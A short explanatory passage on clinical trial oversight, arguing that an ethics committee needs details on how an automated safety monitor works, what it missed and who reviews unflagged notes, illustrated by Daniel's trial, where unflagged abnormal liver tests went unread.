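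The ethics committee needs more detail because it can ask for changes before anyone takes the drug. The sponsor should tell the committee what the monitor looks for, how many true cases it missed in testing, who reads the unflagged notes and who can change the threshold. If the committee in Daniel's trial had known that nobody read the unflagged notes, it could have asked for a doctor to check every abnormal liver test.
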